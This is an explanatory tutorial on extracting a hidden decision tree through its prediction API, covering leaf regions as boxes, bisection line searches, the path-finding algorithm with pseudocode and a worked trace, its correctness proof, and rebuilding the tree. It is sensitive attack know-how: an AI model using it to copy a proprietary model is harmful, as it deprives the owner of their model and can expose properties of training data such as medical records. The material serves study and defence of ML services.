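# Extracting a decision tree through its prediction interface: boundary search and the recovery of every leaf

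## Decision trees behind a prediction interface

A decision tree is a predictive model that puts an input through a sequence of simple tests, such as whether an applicant's age is at most 50, and returns the prediction stored where the tests end. Trees take little compute to run, people can read them, and they are still widely used. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) lists medicine, credit risk and intrusion detection among their current applications. An owner who wants to sell predictions without giving away the tree can keep it on a server and let customers send inputs and read replies. This arrangement is called a prediction interface, or API, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML built services around it.

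Model extraction is the reconstruction of a hidden model from the replies of its prediction interface. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave what they believed to be the first practical method for learning a decision tree exactly from such replies. Their attack, called path-finding, requires only the access that an ordinary paying customer has.

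### How a tree reaches a prediction

A decision tree consists of internal nodes, which contain tests, and leaves, which contain predictions. Computation starts at the topmost node, the root. In the formal model of Tramèr and colleagues, which follows BigML's trees, each internal node has the index i of one feature and a splitting function that maps every possible value of that feature to one of the node's children.

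For a numeric feature with range [a, b], the split is a threshold t between a and b. Inputs with a value of at most t go to one child and the rest go to the other. A categorical feature takes its value from a finite list, such as a set of colours. A node can split the list into two groups, with one child for each group, or have a separate child for every value.

The computation ends at a leaf, and the tree outputs what the leaf holds. In a classification tree, this is a class label, such as "good credit risk", usually with a confidence score that expresses how far to trust the label. In a regression tree, it is a numerical prediction, such as a price. The training records that ended up in a leaf determine its confidence score, so two applicants who land in the same leaf receive the same label and exactly the same score, even if they differ in income, age and everything else.

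### Leaf regions are boxes

Follow one path from the root to a leaf and collect its tests of a single numeric feature xᵢ. Each test contributes a condition of the form xᵢ ≤ t or xᵢ > t. Let u be the smallest threshold among the "at most" conditions and l the largest among the "greater than" conditions. All the conditions hold together exactly when

l < xᵢ ≤ u,

which is one interval. If a bound is missing on either side, the end of the feature's range takes its place, and a feature that the path never tests keeps its full range. The set of inputs that end in a leaf, its leaf region, is thus a box with one interval per feature: a rectangle for two features, a block for three. A categorical feature contributes a set of permitted values in place of an interval.

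These boxes fill the whole input space and never overlap. Every node sends each input to exactly one child, so each input reaches exactly one leaf. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, include both properties in their definition of a tree. They add a requirement that other authors often leave implicit: for each path, some input must satisfy all the conditions. Without it, a tree could have a leaf whose path includes both x ≤ 40 and x > 60. No input would reach that leaf, so no query could show that it exists.

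A small tree will serve as the running example. It has two features, x and y, each an integer from 0 to 100.

```
x ≤ 40?
├─ yes: y ≤ 70?
│       ├─ yes: leaf A
│       └─ no:  leaf B
└─ no:  x ≤ 60?
        ├─ yes: y ≤ 20?
        │       ├─ yes: leaf C
        │       └─ no:  leaf D
        └─ no:  leaf E
```

There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, and the five leaves divide them as follows.

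| Leaf | Interval for x | Interval for y | Inputs in the box | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–40 | 0–70 | 2,911 | 28.5% |
| B | 0–40 | 71–100 | 1,230 | 12.1% |
| C | 41–60 | 0–20 | 420 | 4.1% |
| D | 41–60 | 21–100 | 1,600 | 15.7% |
| E | 61–100 | 0–100 | 4,040 | 39.6% |

The path to leaf E tests x twice, first for "greater than 40" and then for "greater than 60". The second condition makes the first redundant, so 40 does not appear among the bounds of E's box.

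### The attacker's position

The attacker can submit any input, however unrealistic, and can read each reply before choosing the next input. The attacker also knows each feature's name and type, and the range of each numeric feature. This is a mild assumption, since Tramèr and colleagues read this information off BigML's public gallery when they attacked a tree there. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) notes that past queries and responses would let an attacker estimate the ranges for a tree that has been in service for some time. Sander and colleagues observe that the meaning of a feature is often enough to guess its range; a person's height, for example, is always below five metres. Guessing too wide a range adds a few queries, but guessing too narrow a range is worse because the attacker will miss any threshold outside it.

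The attacker has neither the tree nor its training data, apart from any summary statistics that the service publishes. The attacker may not even know that the model is a tree. In that case, Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying one extraction method after another and keeping the copy that agrees best with the target.

Queries are the scarce resource in an extraction attack. In 2016 Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and 1,000 queries on BigML cost between $0.10 and $5 depending on the subscription. Time can matter as much as money. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) gives the example of a free allowance of 1,000 queries a day, under which an attack that needs 3,000 queries takes three days.

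The simplest reason to extract a tree is to avoid prediction fees, since a customer with many predictions to make can copy the tree once and run the copy for free. Others want the copy to prepare for a further attack, a motive that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call reconnaissance in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter, for example, can test messages against it in private until one gets through. Sander and colleagues point out that an attacker can also use the value ranges along each path in later attacks to infer properties of the training records, which in medicine are patient files.

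### The leaf-identity oracle

Some models can be extracted by solving equations. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of d features into a probability, has d + 1 unknown parameters. Its confidence score varies smoothly with the input, so each reply yields one equation, and d + 1 replies are enough to solve for all the parameters. A decision tree gives no such equations because its output is constant within each box of the input space and jumps at the border. A reply can show which box the input fell into, but not how far away the border is or in which direction.

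Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a definition. Give every leaf an identifier. A leaf-identity oracle is an interface that takes a complete input and returns the identifier of the leaf which that input reaches. In the example, the input x = 50, y = 10 returns C, and x = 50, y = 50 returns D. (Some services also accept inputs with features left out, and an attacker can use those to work from the root downwards.)

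The attacker has to build a leaf-identity oracle from ordinary replies, because no service sells access to one. The class label alone is not enough. If the example tree has only two classes, at least three of its five leaves must share a label. The attacker can usually tell such leaves apart by their confidence scores. BigML derives the score from a confidence interval for the prediction at each node and reports it to five decimal places, so two leaves that both predict "good credit risk" might return 0.91342 and 0.88107. An exact match is unlikely because the leaves hold different training records. The label and score together therefore serve as a leaf identifier, although two leaves do sometimes share both (an identifier collision), which damages the attack. Regression trees are easier targets because, as Wang and colleagues note, each leaf typically has its own numerical output.

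Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, call access to a leaf identifier a strong assumption. An owner can block this access by withholding the confidence scores. The assumption was reasonable in 2016, when the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all routinely returned high-precision confidence values.

### What counts as a successful copy

An attacker might be content with high fidelity. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target tree give the same prediction, so it depends on which inputs are counted. It differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth. If the target tree wrongly rejects a borrower, a faithful copy rejects the same borrower.

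A functionally equivalent copy meets a stricter standard. Its prediction f̂(x) must equal the target's prediction f(x) for every input x in the feature space, including inputs that no real customer would send. The copy's internal structure can differ from the target's, and the copy may even be a different kind of model.

The hardest goal is to recover the original node structure, meaning which feature and threshold each node uses and in what order. Replies to complete inputs cannot, in general, determine this structure. The example tree could be rebuilt with "x at most 60" at the root. If the answer is no, the leaf is E. If it is yes, the next node tests "x at most 40", followed by "y at most 70" to separate A from B, or "y at most 20" to separate C from D. The rebuilt tree has the same five boxes and gives the same reply to all 10,201 inputs, so an attacker who sent every one of them still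 could not tell which of the two trees was on the server.

Different trees often have the same prediction function. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) collected the trees that score almost as well as the best possible one on COMPAS, a data set about rearrests. They found about 12,785 trees but only about 2,135 different prediction functions.

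An attacker who only wants free predictions has no use for the tree's structure. Wang and colleagues argue that the structure is valuable to an attacker who wants to study the model, because repeated tests of one feature along a path give clues about that feature's importance and the distribution of the training data. The findings of McTavish and colleagues weaken that argument somewhat. Standard importance scores differ between equivalent trees, and the training procedure usually picks among those trees arbitrarily, so part of what the attacker would learn from the order of the nodes reflects that arbitrary choice.

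Two trees are functionally equivalent if no leaf's box in one overlaps a box in the other that has a different label. Anyone who has both trees can check this pair by pair, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that the check takes only polynomial time. For neural networks, Jagielski and colleagues show that the same question is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. An attacker does not have the target tree, however, and has to judge the copy by sampling. Tramèr and colleagues use two measures, both based on d(f(x), f̂(x)), which is 0 when the two predicted labels agree and 1 when they differ.

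- Test error is the average of d over a test set D of realistic records: R_test = Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)) / |D|, with the sum over the inputs in D.
- Uniform error is the same average over a set U of inputs drawn uniformly at random from the feature space: R_unif = Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)) / |U|. It estimates the fraction of the whole space on which the copy is wrong.

Fidelity on each kind of input is 1 minus the corresponding error. If a copy of the example tree misses the threshold at y = 20 and treats all of C as part of D, and the two leaves have different labels, the uniform error is about 4.1%, the share of C in the table. The test error could be anything from zero upwards, depending on how many real records fall in C. In one experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, a copy of a spam-filter tree agreed with the target on 100.00% of the uniform sample but only 87.20% of the test records, probably because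 real emails are concentrated in boxes that take up almost none of the input space.

For the same geometric reason, zero measured error on uniformly random inputs is weak evidence of functional equivalence for a deep tree. Tramèr and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs for each estimate, which they found large enough for stable results. But a leaf whose path cuts each of twenty different features to half its range occupies about one millionth of the space, and 10,000 random inputs will all miss it about 99 times in 100. A proof that the search cannot overlook a leaf would be better evidence.

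## Finding the boundaries along one feature

The core of path-finding is what Tramèr and colleagues call a line search, a search along a single line through the input space. The attacker takes an input, holds every feature but one fixed, and varies the remaining feature over its whole range to find where the leaf identifier changes. The full attack is guaranteed to reach every leaf only if each line search finds every leaf on its line, so the proof must start by showing this.

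### The search step by step

The attacker first queries the two ends of the feature's range. If both replies carry the same identifier, the search is over. If the identifiers differ, the attacker queries the midpoint and repeats the procedure on each half whose ends return different identifiers. The attacker stops dividing an interval once it is no wider than a chosen precision, ε.

```
LINE_SEARCH(x, i, ε):
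    lo, hi = the two ends of the range of feature i
    id_lo  = reply to x with feature i set to lo
    id_hi  = reply to x with feature i set to hi
    return DIVIDE(lo, id_lo, hi, id_hi)

DIVIDE(lo, id_lo, hi, id_hi):
    if id_lo = id_hi:   return nothing    # one leaf throughout
    if hi − lo ≤ ε:     return lo         # a threshold, to within ε
    mid    = midpoint of lo and hi, rounded down to a multiple of ε
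    id_mid = reply to x with feature i set to mid
    return the results of DIVIDE(lo, id_lo, mid, id_mid)
                      and DIVIDE(mid, id_mid, hi, id_hi)
```

We can search the example tree from the previous section along x, with y fixed at 50. Both features are whole numbers, so ε = 1 is fine enough.

| Query | Value of x | Leaf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | |
| 2 | 100 | E | ends differ: divide 0–100 |
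| 3 | 50 | D | divide 0–50 and 50–100 |
| 4 | 25 | A | divide 25–50 |
| 5 | 37 | A | divide 37–50 |
| 6 | 43 | D | divide 37–43 |
| 7 | 40 | A | divide 40–43 |
| 8 | 41 | D | threshold at 40 |
| 9 | 75 | E | divide 50–75 |
| 10 | 62 | E | divide 50–62 |
| 11 | 56 | D | divide 56–62 |
| 12 | 59 | D | divide 59–62 |
| 13 | 60 | D | divide 60–62 |
| 14 | 61 | E | threshold at 60 |

After query 4, the attacker knows that the replies at 0 and 25 are both A, so it skips the 24 values in between. Skipping stretches like this lets the attacker find the leaf for all 101 values of x on this line in 14 queries.

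### Why equal ends are enough

The search can safely drop the stretch from 0 to 25 only if no other leaf can lie between two points that both return A. The shape of the leaf regions guarantees that none can.

A leaf's box is defined by one condition per feature, which for a numeric feature j is lⱼ < xⱼ ≤ uⱼ. Along a line where only feature i varies, each condition on another feature is either true everywhere or false everywhere. If any of them is false, the line misses the box. If all of them are true, the line is in the box exactly when lᵢ < xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, which is a single interval, so a line that leaves the box cannot re-enter it further along.

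Now suppose that every leaf has its own identifier and that two points p < q on the line return the same one. Both points are then in the same leaf. That leaf occupies a single interval of the line, so no other leaf can lie between p and q.

When the search ends, every stretch of the range either holds a single leaf, because both ends returned the same identifier, or has different identifiers at its ends and is at most ε wide, which is why the attacker stopped dividing it. The attacker has queried both ends of every stretch, so a leaf that appears in none of the replies must lie strictly between the ends of a short stretch, which makes its interval narrower than ε. The search therefore finds every leaf that covers at least ε of the line.

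The search also raises no false alarms, since different identifiers at the ends of a stretch mean that at least one threshold lies between them. The proof requires unique identifiers, because if two leaves give the same reply, ends with matching replies may belong to different leaves.

### Why the other features stay fixed

With y fixed at 50, every test of y in the example tree has the same answer for the whole line. "y at most 70" is always true and "y at most 20" is always false. Those two nodes no longer decide anything, and the tree shrinks to a step function of x:

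- leaf A for 0 ≤ x ≤ 40
- leaf D for 40 < x ≤ 60
- leaf E for 60 < x ≤ 100

Only the outcomes of tests on x can change along this line, so every change of leaf occurs at the value of a threshold on x.

If an attacker moves two features at once, the identifiers alone don't show which feature's test caused a change of leaf. Consider the straight line from (50, 50), which is in leaf D, to (30, 80), which is in leaf B. A box also meets a slanted line in a single interval, so bisection works as well as before, and it finds that the line passes from D into A at (40, 65). A test of x near 40 would explain this change, but so would a test of y near 65.

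The attacker could use more queries to find out which feature's threshold was crossed. The point (42, 62) lies on the line just before the crossing and returns D. Changing only its x value gives (40, 62), which returns A, so the threshold belongs to x. When d features change along the line, this check can take up to d − 1 extra queries at every crossing, because the attacker has to change the features one after another until the leaf changes. A search along one feature identifies the feature without these extra queries.

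### One line shows only part of the tree

Because the search holds the other features fixed, the thresholds it finds depend on the values chosen for them. With x fixed at 50, a search along y finds only the threshold at 20. It misses the threshold at 70 because the root sends every input on this line to the other side of the tree. With x fixed at 20, the search finds 70 but not 20. With x fixed at 80, both ends of the y range return E, so the search stops after two queries without finding a threshold, although the tree tests y in two nodes. An attacker who finds no change along a feature therefore cannot conclude that the model ignores it.

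A line search finds every threshold for the searched feature on the path of its starting input. Suppose a node on that path tests x at t. Take two inputs on the line, one with x just below t and one with x just above. Both match the starting input on every other feature, so only an earlier test of x could keep one of them from reaching the node. Such a test would leave one of the node's children unreachable, which the definition of a tree used here rules out. The node therefore receives both inputs and sends them to different children, so they end in different leaves and the search detects a change at t, to within ε. For example, the path from (80, 50) to leaf E tests x at 40 and again at 60, and a search along x from that input finds both thresholds.

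The line search does not show that both tests belong to the path to E. It finds 40 as the border between A and D, and the replies would be the same if the path to E had no test at 40, as in the rebuilt tree of the previous section. Wang and colleagues consider this a flaw of the line search because they want to recover repeated tests of a feature as well as the predictions.

An attacker who starts in leaf A at (20, 50) and searches along the line (x, 50) also discovers leaves D and E and has an input that reaches each of them. The full attack queues such inputs and searches from them later.

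### The cost of one line

Let R be the width of the feature's range. Each halving cuts the interval around a threshold in two, so the attacker gets from R down to ε in about log₂(R/ε) steps. A line with c changes of leaf then costs at most

2 + c · ⌈log₂(R/ε)⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up and the 2 stands for the two ends. Tramèr and colleagues give the same rate, at most log₂(b/ε) queries per threshold for a feature with range 0 to b, and both Wang and colleagues and Sander and colleagues adopt it.

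In the worked example R is 100 and ε is 1. Since log₂(100) is about 6.6, each threshold needs at most 7 midpoints, so finding two thresholds takes at most 16 queries. It took 14 here because the two searches shared the midpoint at 50, and rounding down happened to shorten the search for the threshold at 40 by one step. The search along y at x = 50 finds one threshold in 9 queries. A line that stays within one leaf takes 2 queries, whatever the range and precision.

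The number of queries grows slowly as the precision gets finer. Tramèr and colleagues set ε to 0.001 in their experiments on BigML trees. For a feature with a range of 100, this raises the number of midpoints per threshold from 7 to 17, so a line with two thresholds takes at most 36 queries. Trying every value at that precision would take 100,001.

In bisection, each midpoint depends on the replies before it, so the attacker has to wait for an answer before choosing the next query. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues could not send their line searches to Amazon's service as a batch, even though the service accepted batches of inputs. Once the midpoint's reply is in, the two halves of an interval are independent and an attacker could search both at the same time, but the queries for any one threshold still have to run one after another.

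### What the precision guarantees

The line search recovers a real-valued threshold t only to within ε. It narrows t to a final interval, lo ≤ t < hi, and reports lo, which is t rounded down to a multiple of ε. If the tree splits at 40.2738 and ε is 0.001, the attacker obtains 40.273.

Tramèr and colleagues observe that the rounded value works as well as the exact threshold for any input that is a multiple of ε. An input of 40.273 passes both "at most 40.2738" and "at most 40.273", and an input of 40.274 fails both. The copy is wrong only for finer values such as 40.2735, which passes the target's test and fails the copy's. If customers never submit more than three decimals, the error does not affect them. For a feature that can take any real value, the copy is not functionally equivalent in the strict sense, because it differs from the target on a slice of width less than ε beside each threshold.

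Sander and colleagues' attack also bisects one feature while holding the others fixed, but it rounds differently. In their example, the feature runs from 2 to 7 and ε is 0.5. The attacker queries 4.5, 3.25, 2.625 and 2.938, which leaves an interval from 2.938 to 3.25, and takes its middle, 3.094, as the threshold. Using the middle halves the largest possible error.

Narrow leaves are a bigger danger than rounding. Suppose x can take real values and the example tree has an additional leaf F for 40 < x ≤ 40.4. With ε = 1, the last two queries around the threshold are still x = 40, which returns A, and x = 41, which returns D. The attacker records a single border between A and D and has no sign that F exists. Searches along other features don't help either if the attacker only uses x values that are multiples of ε, because none of these lie between 40 and 40.4. The whole attack therefore misses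 any tests the tree applies within that strip and any leaves below them.

Tramèr and colleagues exclude this case in their correctness proof by assuming that no two splits on a numeric feature are closer together than ε, and Wang and colleagues assume the same. An attacker cannot check this assumption in advance. By the proof above, however, a stretch with equal ends contains no other leaf, so a hidden leaf can only be inside one of the short intervals around the borders that the search has already reported. Searching just these intervals again with ε = 0.001 instead of 1 takes 10 more queries per border. This would expose F, but not a leaf narrower than 0.001. If a feature can take any real value, no finite number of queries can rule out hidden leaves.

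A sensible ε also depends on the feature. A precision of 0.001 is finer than necessary for a person's age but might be far too coarse for a chemical concentration. Sander and colleagues tune ε by experiment for each data set. Wang and colleagues use ε as the size of the step that carries an input across a threshold they have found. They warn that such a small step may have no effect on a feature with large integer values, and they also recommend finding a suitable value by trial.

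### Categorical features

Bisection doesn't work on a categorical feature because its values have no order. Suppose a node sends red and yellow to one leaf and blue to another. If the attacker lists the colours as red, blue, yellow, queries for the first and last colours return the same identifier, but a query for blue returns a different one. Matching identifiers at the two ends don't show that every value between them reaches the same leaf, because a leaf's permitted values can be any subset of the list.

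The attacker therefore tries each value in turn, again with all other features fixed. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that tests an object's size and colour. The current input has size 50 and colour red. The attacker queries each of the five possible colours once. Only red leads to the current leaf, so the attacker records "colour is red" as a condition of that leaf. Blue and green lead to two further leaves, while yellow and orange share another one. The rest of the attack needs only one colour per new leaf, so the attacker keeps blue, green and either yellow or orange.

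Searching a categorical feature with k possible values takes k queries, while the number of queries for a numeric feature grows only with the logarithm of its range. A feature that lists the fifty US states takes 50 queries, whether or not the tree splits on it. However, the search needs no precision setting, and it can't miss a change between tested values because it tests every value. Wang and colleagues consider categorical features the easier case and concentrate on numeric ones. A yes-or-no feature takes the fewest queries, because its two values are also the two ends of its range.

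### Line searches before path-finding

Searching along one feature at a time predates the attack on trees. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who can submit messages to a filter and see only whether it flags them. The filter is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and flags the message if the sum exceeds a threshold T. The spammer wants to know the weights to find the smallest change that gets a message through.

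The attack starts with one flagged message and one accepted message. The attacker changes the features of the flagged message one at a time until they match the accepted one. At some point the verdict flips, and the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. Lowd and Meek call the two messages on either side of the flip a sign witness, because they differ only in that feature and the attacker can tell from them whether its weight is positive or negative. The check on the point (42, 62) above used the same idea.

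Next, the attacker bisects along this feature to get very close to the border between flagged and accepted messages. Multiplying all the weights and T by the same positive number doesn't change any verdict, so the attacker can treat this feature's weight as 1 or −1. The attacker then moves the feature one unit away from the border, into the accepted side, to produce a message whose sum is almost exactly 1 below T.

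From that message, the attacker runs one line search for every other feature. The search moves the feature in exponentially growing steps until the verdict flips, then bisects, because Lowd and Meek do not assume a known range. If raising a feature by 4 is just enough to make up the missing 1, its weight is 1/4. If very large moves in both directions don't flip the verdict, the feature gets a weight of zero.

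One boundary point per feature is enough to determine a linear classifier's whole border, because that border is a single flat surface. A line along one feature crosses it at most once. The border's slope is also the same everywhere, so a weight measured from one message holds for all messages.

Tramèr and colleagues also used the line search on a kind of model that falls between a linear classifier and a tree. Amazon's service by default sorted the values of each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight in a logistic regression. The output was a step function along every numeric feature, so the search that finds thresholds in a tree also found the edges of the bins. One search per feature found all of its edges, because the service binned each feature separately before the regression combined them, which put the edges in the same places on every line along that feature.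 For a small model with two features, finding the edges to a precision of 0.001 and solving for the weights took 278 queries and cost three cents.

A decision tree has multiple borders, and each applies only to the inputs that reach its node. In the example tree, the threshold at y = 20 applies only where x is between 41 and 60, and the one at y = 70 only where x is at most 40. A crossing found on one line therefore doesn't reveal the borders that apply to other inputs, so the attacker has to repeat the search from inputs in other leaves.

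## From one leaf to all leaves

A line search gives the attacker an input in every other leaf that the line crosses. Path-finding starts further searches from each of these inputs and stops when it finds no new leaves.

### The algorithm

The attacker keeps a queue of inputs to examine and a table of the leaves explored so far. The table starts empty, and the queue starts with one random input, though any point in the input space would work.

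The attacker queries the tree with an input from the queue and reads the leaf identifier in the reply. If the table already contains that leaf, the attacker discards the input. Otherwise, the attacker searches along each feature in turn, holding the other features at this input's values. The interval that contains the input's own value becomes the leaf's condition on that feature. For every other leaf the search finds, the attacker adds to the queue a copy of the input with the searched feature changed to a value in that leaf's interval.

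```
PATH_FINDING(start, ε):
    queue = [start]
    table = {}                           # one entry per leaf
    while queue is not empty:
        x  = next input from queue
        id = reply to x
        if id is in table: continue      # leaf already explored
        for each feature i:
            cut the range of i at the thresholds from LINE_SEARCH(x, i, ε)
            for each resulting interval (α, β]:
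                if xᵢ lies in it:  add "α < xᵢ ≤ β" to table[id]
                else:              add x with feature i set to β to queue
    return table
```

This version assumes numeric features. For a categorical feature, the value-by-value search replaces the line search and gives both the leaf's condition and the inputs to add to the queue.

A node with threshold t sends values of at most t one way, so the upper end β of each interval belongs to that interval, while the lower end α usually belongs to the leaf before it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore queue β. The line search has already queried it, either as the last value before a threshold or as the end of the feature's range, so an attacker who stores the replies already knows which leaf each queued input reaches.

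One search per feature is enough to find a leaf's whole box. Each search follows a line through the box from one side to the other, so the attacker would record the same interval starting from any other input in that leaf.

### A trace on the example tree

Suppose the attacker starts at (50, 50) in the example tree and takes inputs from the queue in the order they were added. The table shows the five rounds in which the attacker explores a new leaf. The letter after each queued input is the leaf it reaches.

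| Round | Starting input | Leaf | Interval for x | Interval for y | Inputs queued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50, 50) | D | 41–60 | 21–100 | (40, 50) A, (100, 50) E, (50, 20) C |
| 2 | (40, 50) | A | 0–40 | 0–70 | (60, 50) D, (100, 50) E, (40, 100) B |
| 3 | (100, 50) | E | 61–100 | 0–100 | (40, 50) A, (60, 50) D |
| 4 | (50, 20) | C | 41–60 | 0–20 | (40, 20) A, (100, 20) E, (50, 100) D |
| 5 | (40, 100) | B | 0–40 | 71–100 | (60, 100) D, (100, 100) E, (40, 70) A |

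In the first round, the attacker finds A and E by searching along x, and C by searching along y. The attacker misses B, even though the boxes of B and D share a border, because they touch only where y is above 70 and the search along x runs at y = 50. The attacker finds B in the second round by searching along y from leaf A.

Altogether, 15 inputs pass through the queue, including the first. Five of them lead to new leaves, and the attacker discards the other ten. The input (100, 50), for example, joins the queue twice, from D and from A. After the fifth round, only inputs in known leaves remain, so the queue empties and the attack ends with the correct box for every leaf.

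The attacker finds the leaves in a different order when starting from a different input. The input (50, 80) is also in leaf D, but the first search along x from there finds B instead of A. The attacker then finds A by searching along y from B.

An attacker who runs out of queries early still has a useful partial result, because each finished entry is exact. After three rounds, the table contains the boxes of D, A and E, which cover 83.8% of all inputs. The attacker also knows that at least two more leaves exist, since inputs that reach C and B are still in the queue.

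### Why the search reaches every leaf

The trace shows that the attack can miss a neighbouring leaf in one round and find it in another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the attack eventually finds every leaf from any starting input.

The attack eventually stops because its queue of inputs empties. The attacker adds inputs only while exploring a new leaf, each exploration adds a limited number, and a tree has finitely many leaves.

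The proof that no leaf is missing by then uses the positions of leaves in the tree. The depth of a node is the number of steps from the root to it. The deepest common ancestor of two leaves is the last node that their paths from the root share. In the example, the paths to A and B share the root and then the node "y at most 70", which is their deepest common ancestor. The paths to B and D share only the root.

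Suppose the attack has ended and has missed at least one leaf. Let V be an explored leaf and M a missed leaf, chosen so that their deepest common ancestor N is as deep as possible. Let i be the feature that N tests. V and M are below different children of N.

When the attacker explored V, one search ran along a line on which only feature i varies. This line must enter the part of the tree below N that contains M. Tramèr and colleagues state this step briefly, but we can check it by combining two inputs. Let v be the input from which the attacker searched V, and let m be any input that reaches M. We then replace feature i of v with its value in m and leave the other features of v unchanged.

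The mixed input is on the line that the attacker searched. It has the same value of i as m and the same values of all other features as v. Because m and v both reach N, the mixed input passes every test above N and reaches N too. At N the tree tests only i, so the mixed input goes the same way as m and ends in some leaf W below the same child of N as M.

The line search found W, and the attacker queued an input that reaches it. The queue is now empty, so the attacker must have explored W. If W is M, the attacker did not miss M. If W is a different leaf, the paths of W and M share N and at least one node below it. W and M are then an explored leaf and a missed leaf with a deeper common ancestor than N, but we chose V and M as the pair with the deepest common ancestor. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the attacker cannot have missed a leaf.

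The same argument shows how the attacker gets from one leaf to another. In the example, the attacker can go from D to B using v = (50, 50) and m = (20, 90). The two leaves separate at the root, which tests x, so the mixed input is (20, 50). This input reaches A, which shares one more node with B than D does. A and B separate at the test of y, so a search along y from A reaches B.

Each step brings the attacker at least one level closer to the missing leaf, so the number of steps never exceeds the number of tests on that leaf's path. One of the trees that Tramèr and colleagues attacked predicts a US state from tax records. It has 318 leaves but a depth of only 8, so at most 8 steps separate any leaf from the starting input.

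The attack searches every feature at every leaf because the attacker doesn't know which feature the common ancestor tests. An attacker who searched only along x from A, perhaps because x had produced more leaves so far, would never find B.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on two assumptions about the target. The first is that every leaf has a unique identifier. The line search already depends on this, and path-finding uses the identifiers to decide which inputs to discard. If B had the same identifier as E, the attacker would find the threshold at y = 70 but discard (40, 100), because E would already be in the table.

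The second assumption, also made for the line search, is that the tree does not split any numeric feature into intervals narrower than ε. Otherwise the attacker might never queue an input that reaches the leaf W in the proof.

The proof uses an input m that reaches the missed leaf, so it covers every leaf that at least one input can reach. It therefore does not need the requirement, common in formal definitions of a tree, that each path has at least one input that can follow it.

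Three of the eight BigML trees in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments had a unique identifier for every leaf: the tree for tax records, a tree with 49 leaves that predicts medical charges, and a tree with 155 leaves that predicts the price of Bitcoin. All three copies agreed with their targets on 100% of both the test records and the uniform sample, as expected from the proof.

### Why the target must be a tree

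The proof uses the common ancestors of leaves, so the target must be a tree, not just any model that divides the input space into boxes. The model below has two features, each ranging from 0 to 30, and divides the square into five rectangles. Each letter stands for a 10-by-10 cell, with x increasing to the right and y increasing upwards.

```
S  R  R
S  M  Q
P  P  Q
```

Suppose each rectangle has a unique identifier and the attacker starts at (5, 5), in the bottom left corner. The search along x covers the bottom row and finds Q. The search along y covers the left column and finds S. The attacker queues (30, 5) and (5, 30). From these inputs, the searches along the right column and the top row both find R, and the attacker queues (30, 30). The searches from there cover the top row and the right column again. Every other input in the queue belongs to a known rectangle, so the attack ends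 without querying any input in M.

No tree with one leaf per rectangle can produce this division. Its root would have to split the whole square along a straight line without cutting any of the rectangles, but a cut at x = 10 goes through P, one at x = 20 through R, one at y = 10 through Q, and one at y = 20 through S. A model made of a list of rules, one per rectangle, could produce it. An attacker who mistook such a model for a tree might copy it perfectly or might miss M, depending on the starting input. From (15, 5), for example, the search along y would pass through M.

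### What the attacker has at the end

The attack returns a table that lists a box for each leaf, along with the leaf's prediction. To predict the output for a new input, the attacker finds the box that contains it and returns the stored label and score. The table isn't a tree, but it is functionally equivalent to the original tree, apart from the rounding of thresholds to a multiple of ε.

The rounding leaves no gaps between boxes, because every line search that crosses a threshold rounds it down to the same multiple of ε, whatever the values of the other features. In the trace, the attacker finds the border at x = 40 whether y is 50, 20 or 100, so the boxes on both sides fit together exactly.

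Because the boxes should fill the whole space, the attacker can check the table by adding up their sizes. In the example, the five boxes contain all 10,201 inputs. For real-valued features, the attacker multiplies the widths of the intervals to get the volume of each box. If the total falls short, a box is missing. The four rectangles that the attacker found in the square without M cover only eight ninths of it.

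This check needs no queries, and it detects a missing box that a random sample might not hit. But it cannot confirm that both assumptions hold. If a leaf is narrower than ε, the attacker records the leaves on either side of it as touching, so the table shows no gap. The attacker can also record two neighbouring leaves with the same identifier as one larger box.

### Rebuilding a tree from the boxes

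Searching a list of boxes is slower than running a tree. For the tree that predicts a US state, the attacker might have to compare an input with up to 318 boxes, while the tree needs at most eight tests. An attacker with many predictions to make would therefore want to turn the list back into a tree.

Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm outputs a list of conditions for each leaf. The procedure below for rebuilding the tree from these lists follows from the way a tree divides the input space, but it is not part of their paper.

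```
REBUILD(boxes):
    if only one box is left: return a leaf with its prediction
    find a feature i and a threshold t that cut no box,
        with at least one box on each side
    return a node "xᵢ ≤ t?" with
        yes: REBUILD(the boxes at or below t)
        no:  REBUILD(the boxes above t)
```

A threshold cuts a box if the box contains values on both sides of it. The only candidates are the borders that already appear in the table, so the attacker can test them one by one without any further queries. The example has four:

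| Threshold | Boxes it cuts | Possible root? |
|---|---|---|
| x = 40 | none | yes |
| x = 60 | none | yes |
| y = 20 | A and E | no |
| y = 70 | D and E | no |

If the attacker splits at x = 40, A and B go to one side and C, D and E to the other. The threshold y = 70 separates A from B. On the other side, y = 20 still cuts E, so the attacker has to split at x = 60 first and can then separate C from D at y = 20. The result is the original tree.

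A split on a categorical feature uses a group of values instead of a threshold. If a box permits several values, such as yellow and orange, those values must stay in the same group, so the attacker merges all groups that share a value. If at least two groups remain, a node can split the boxes between them.

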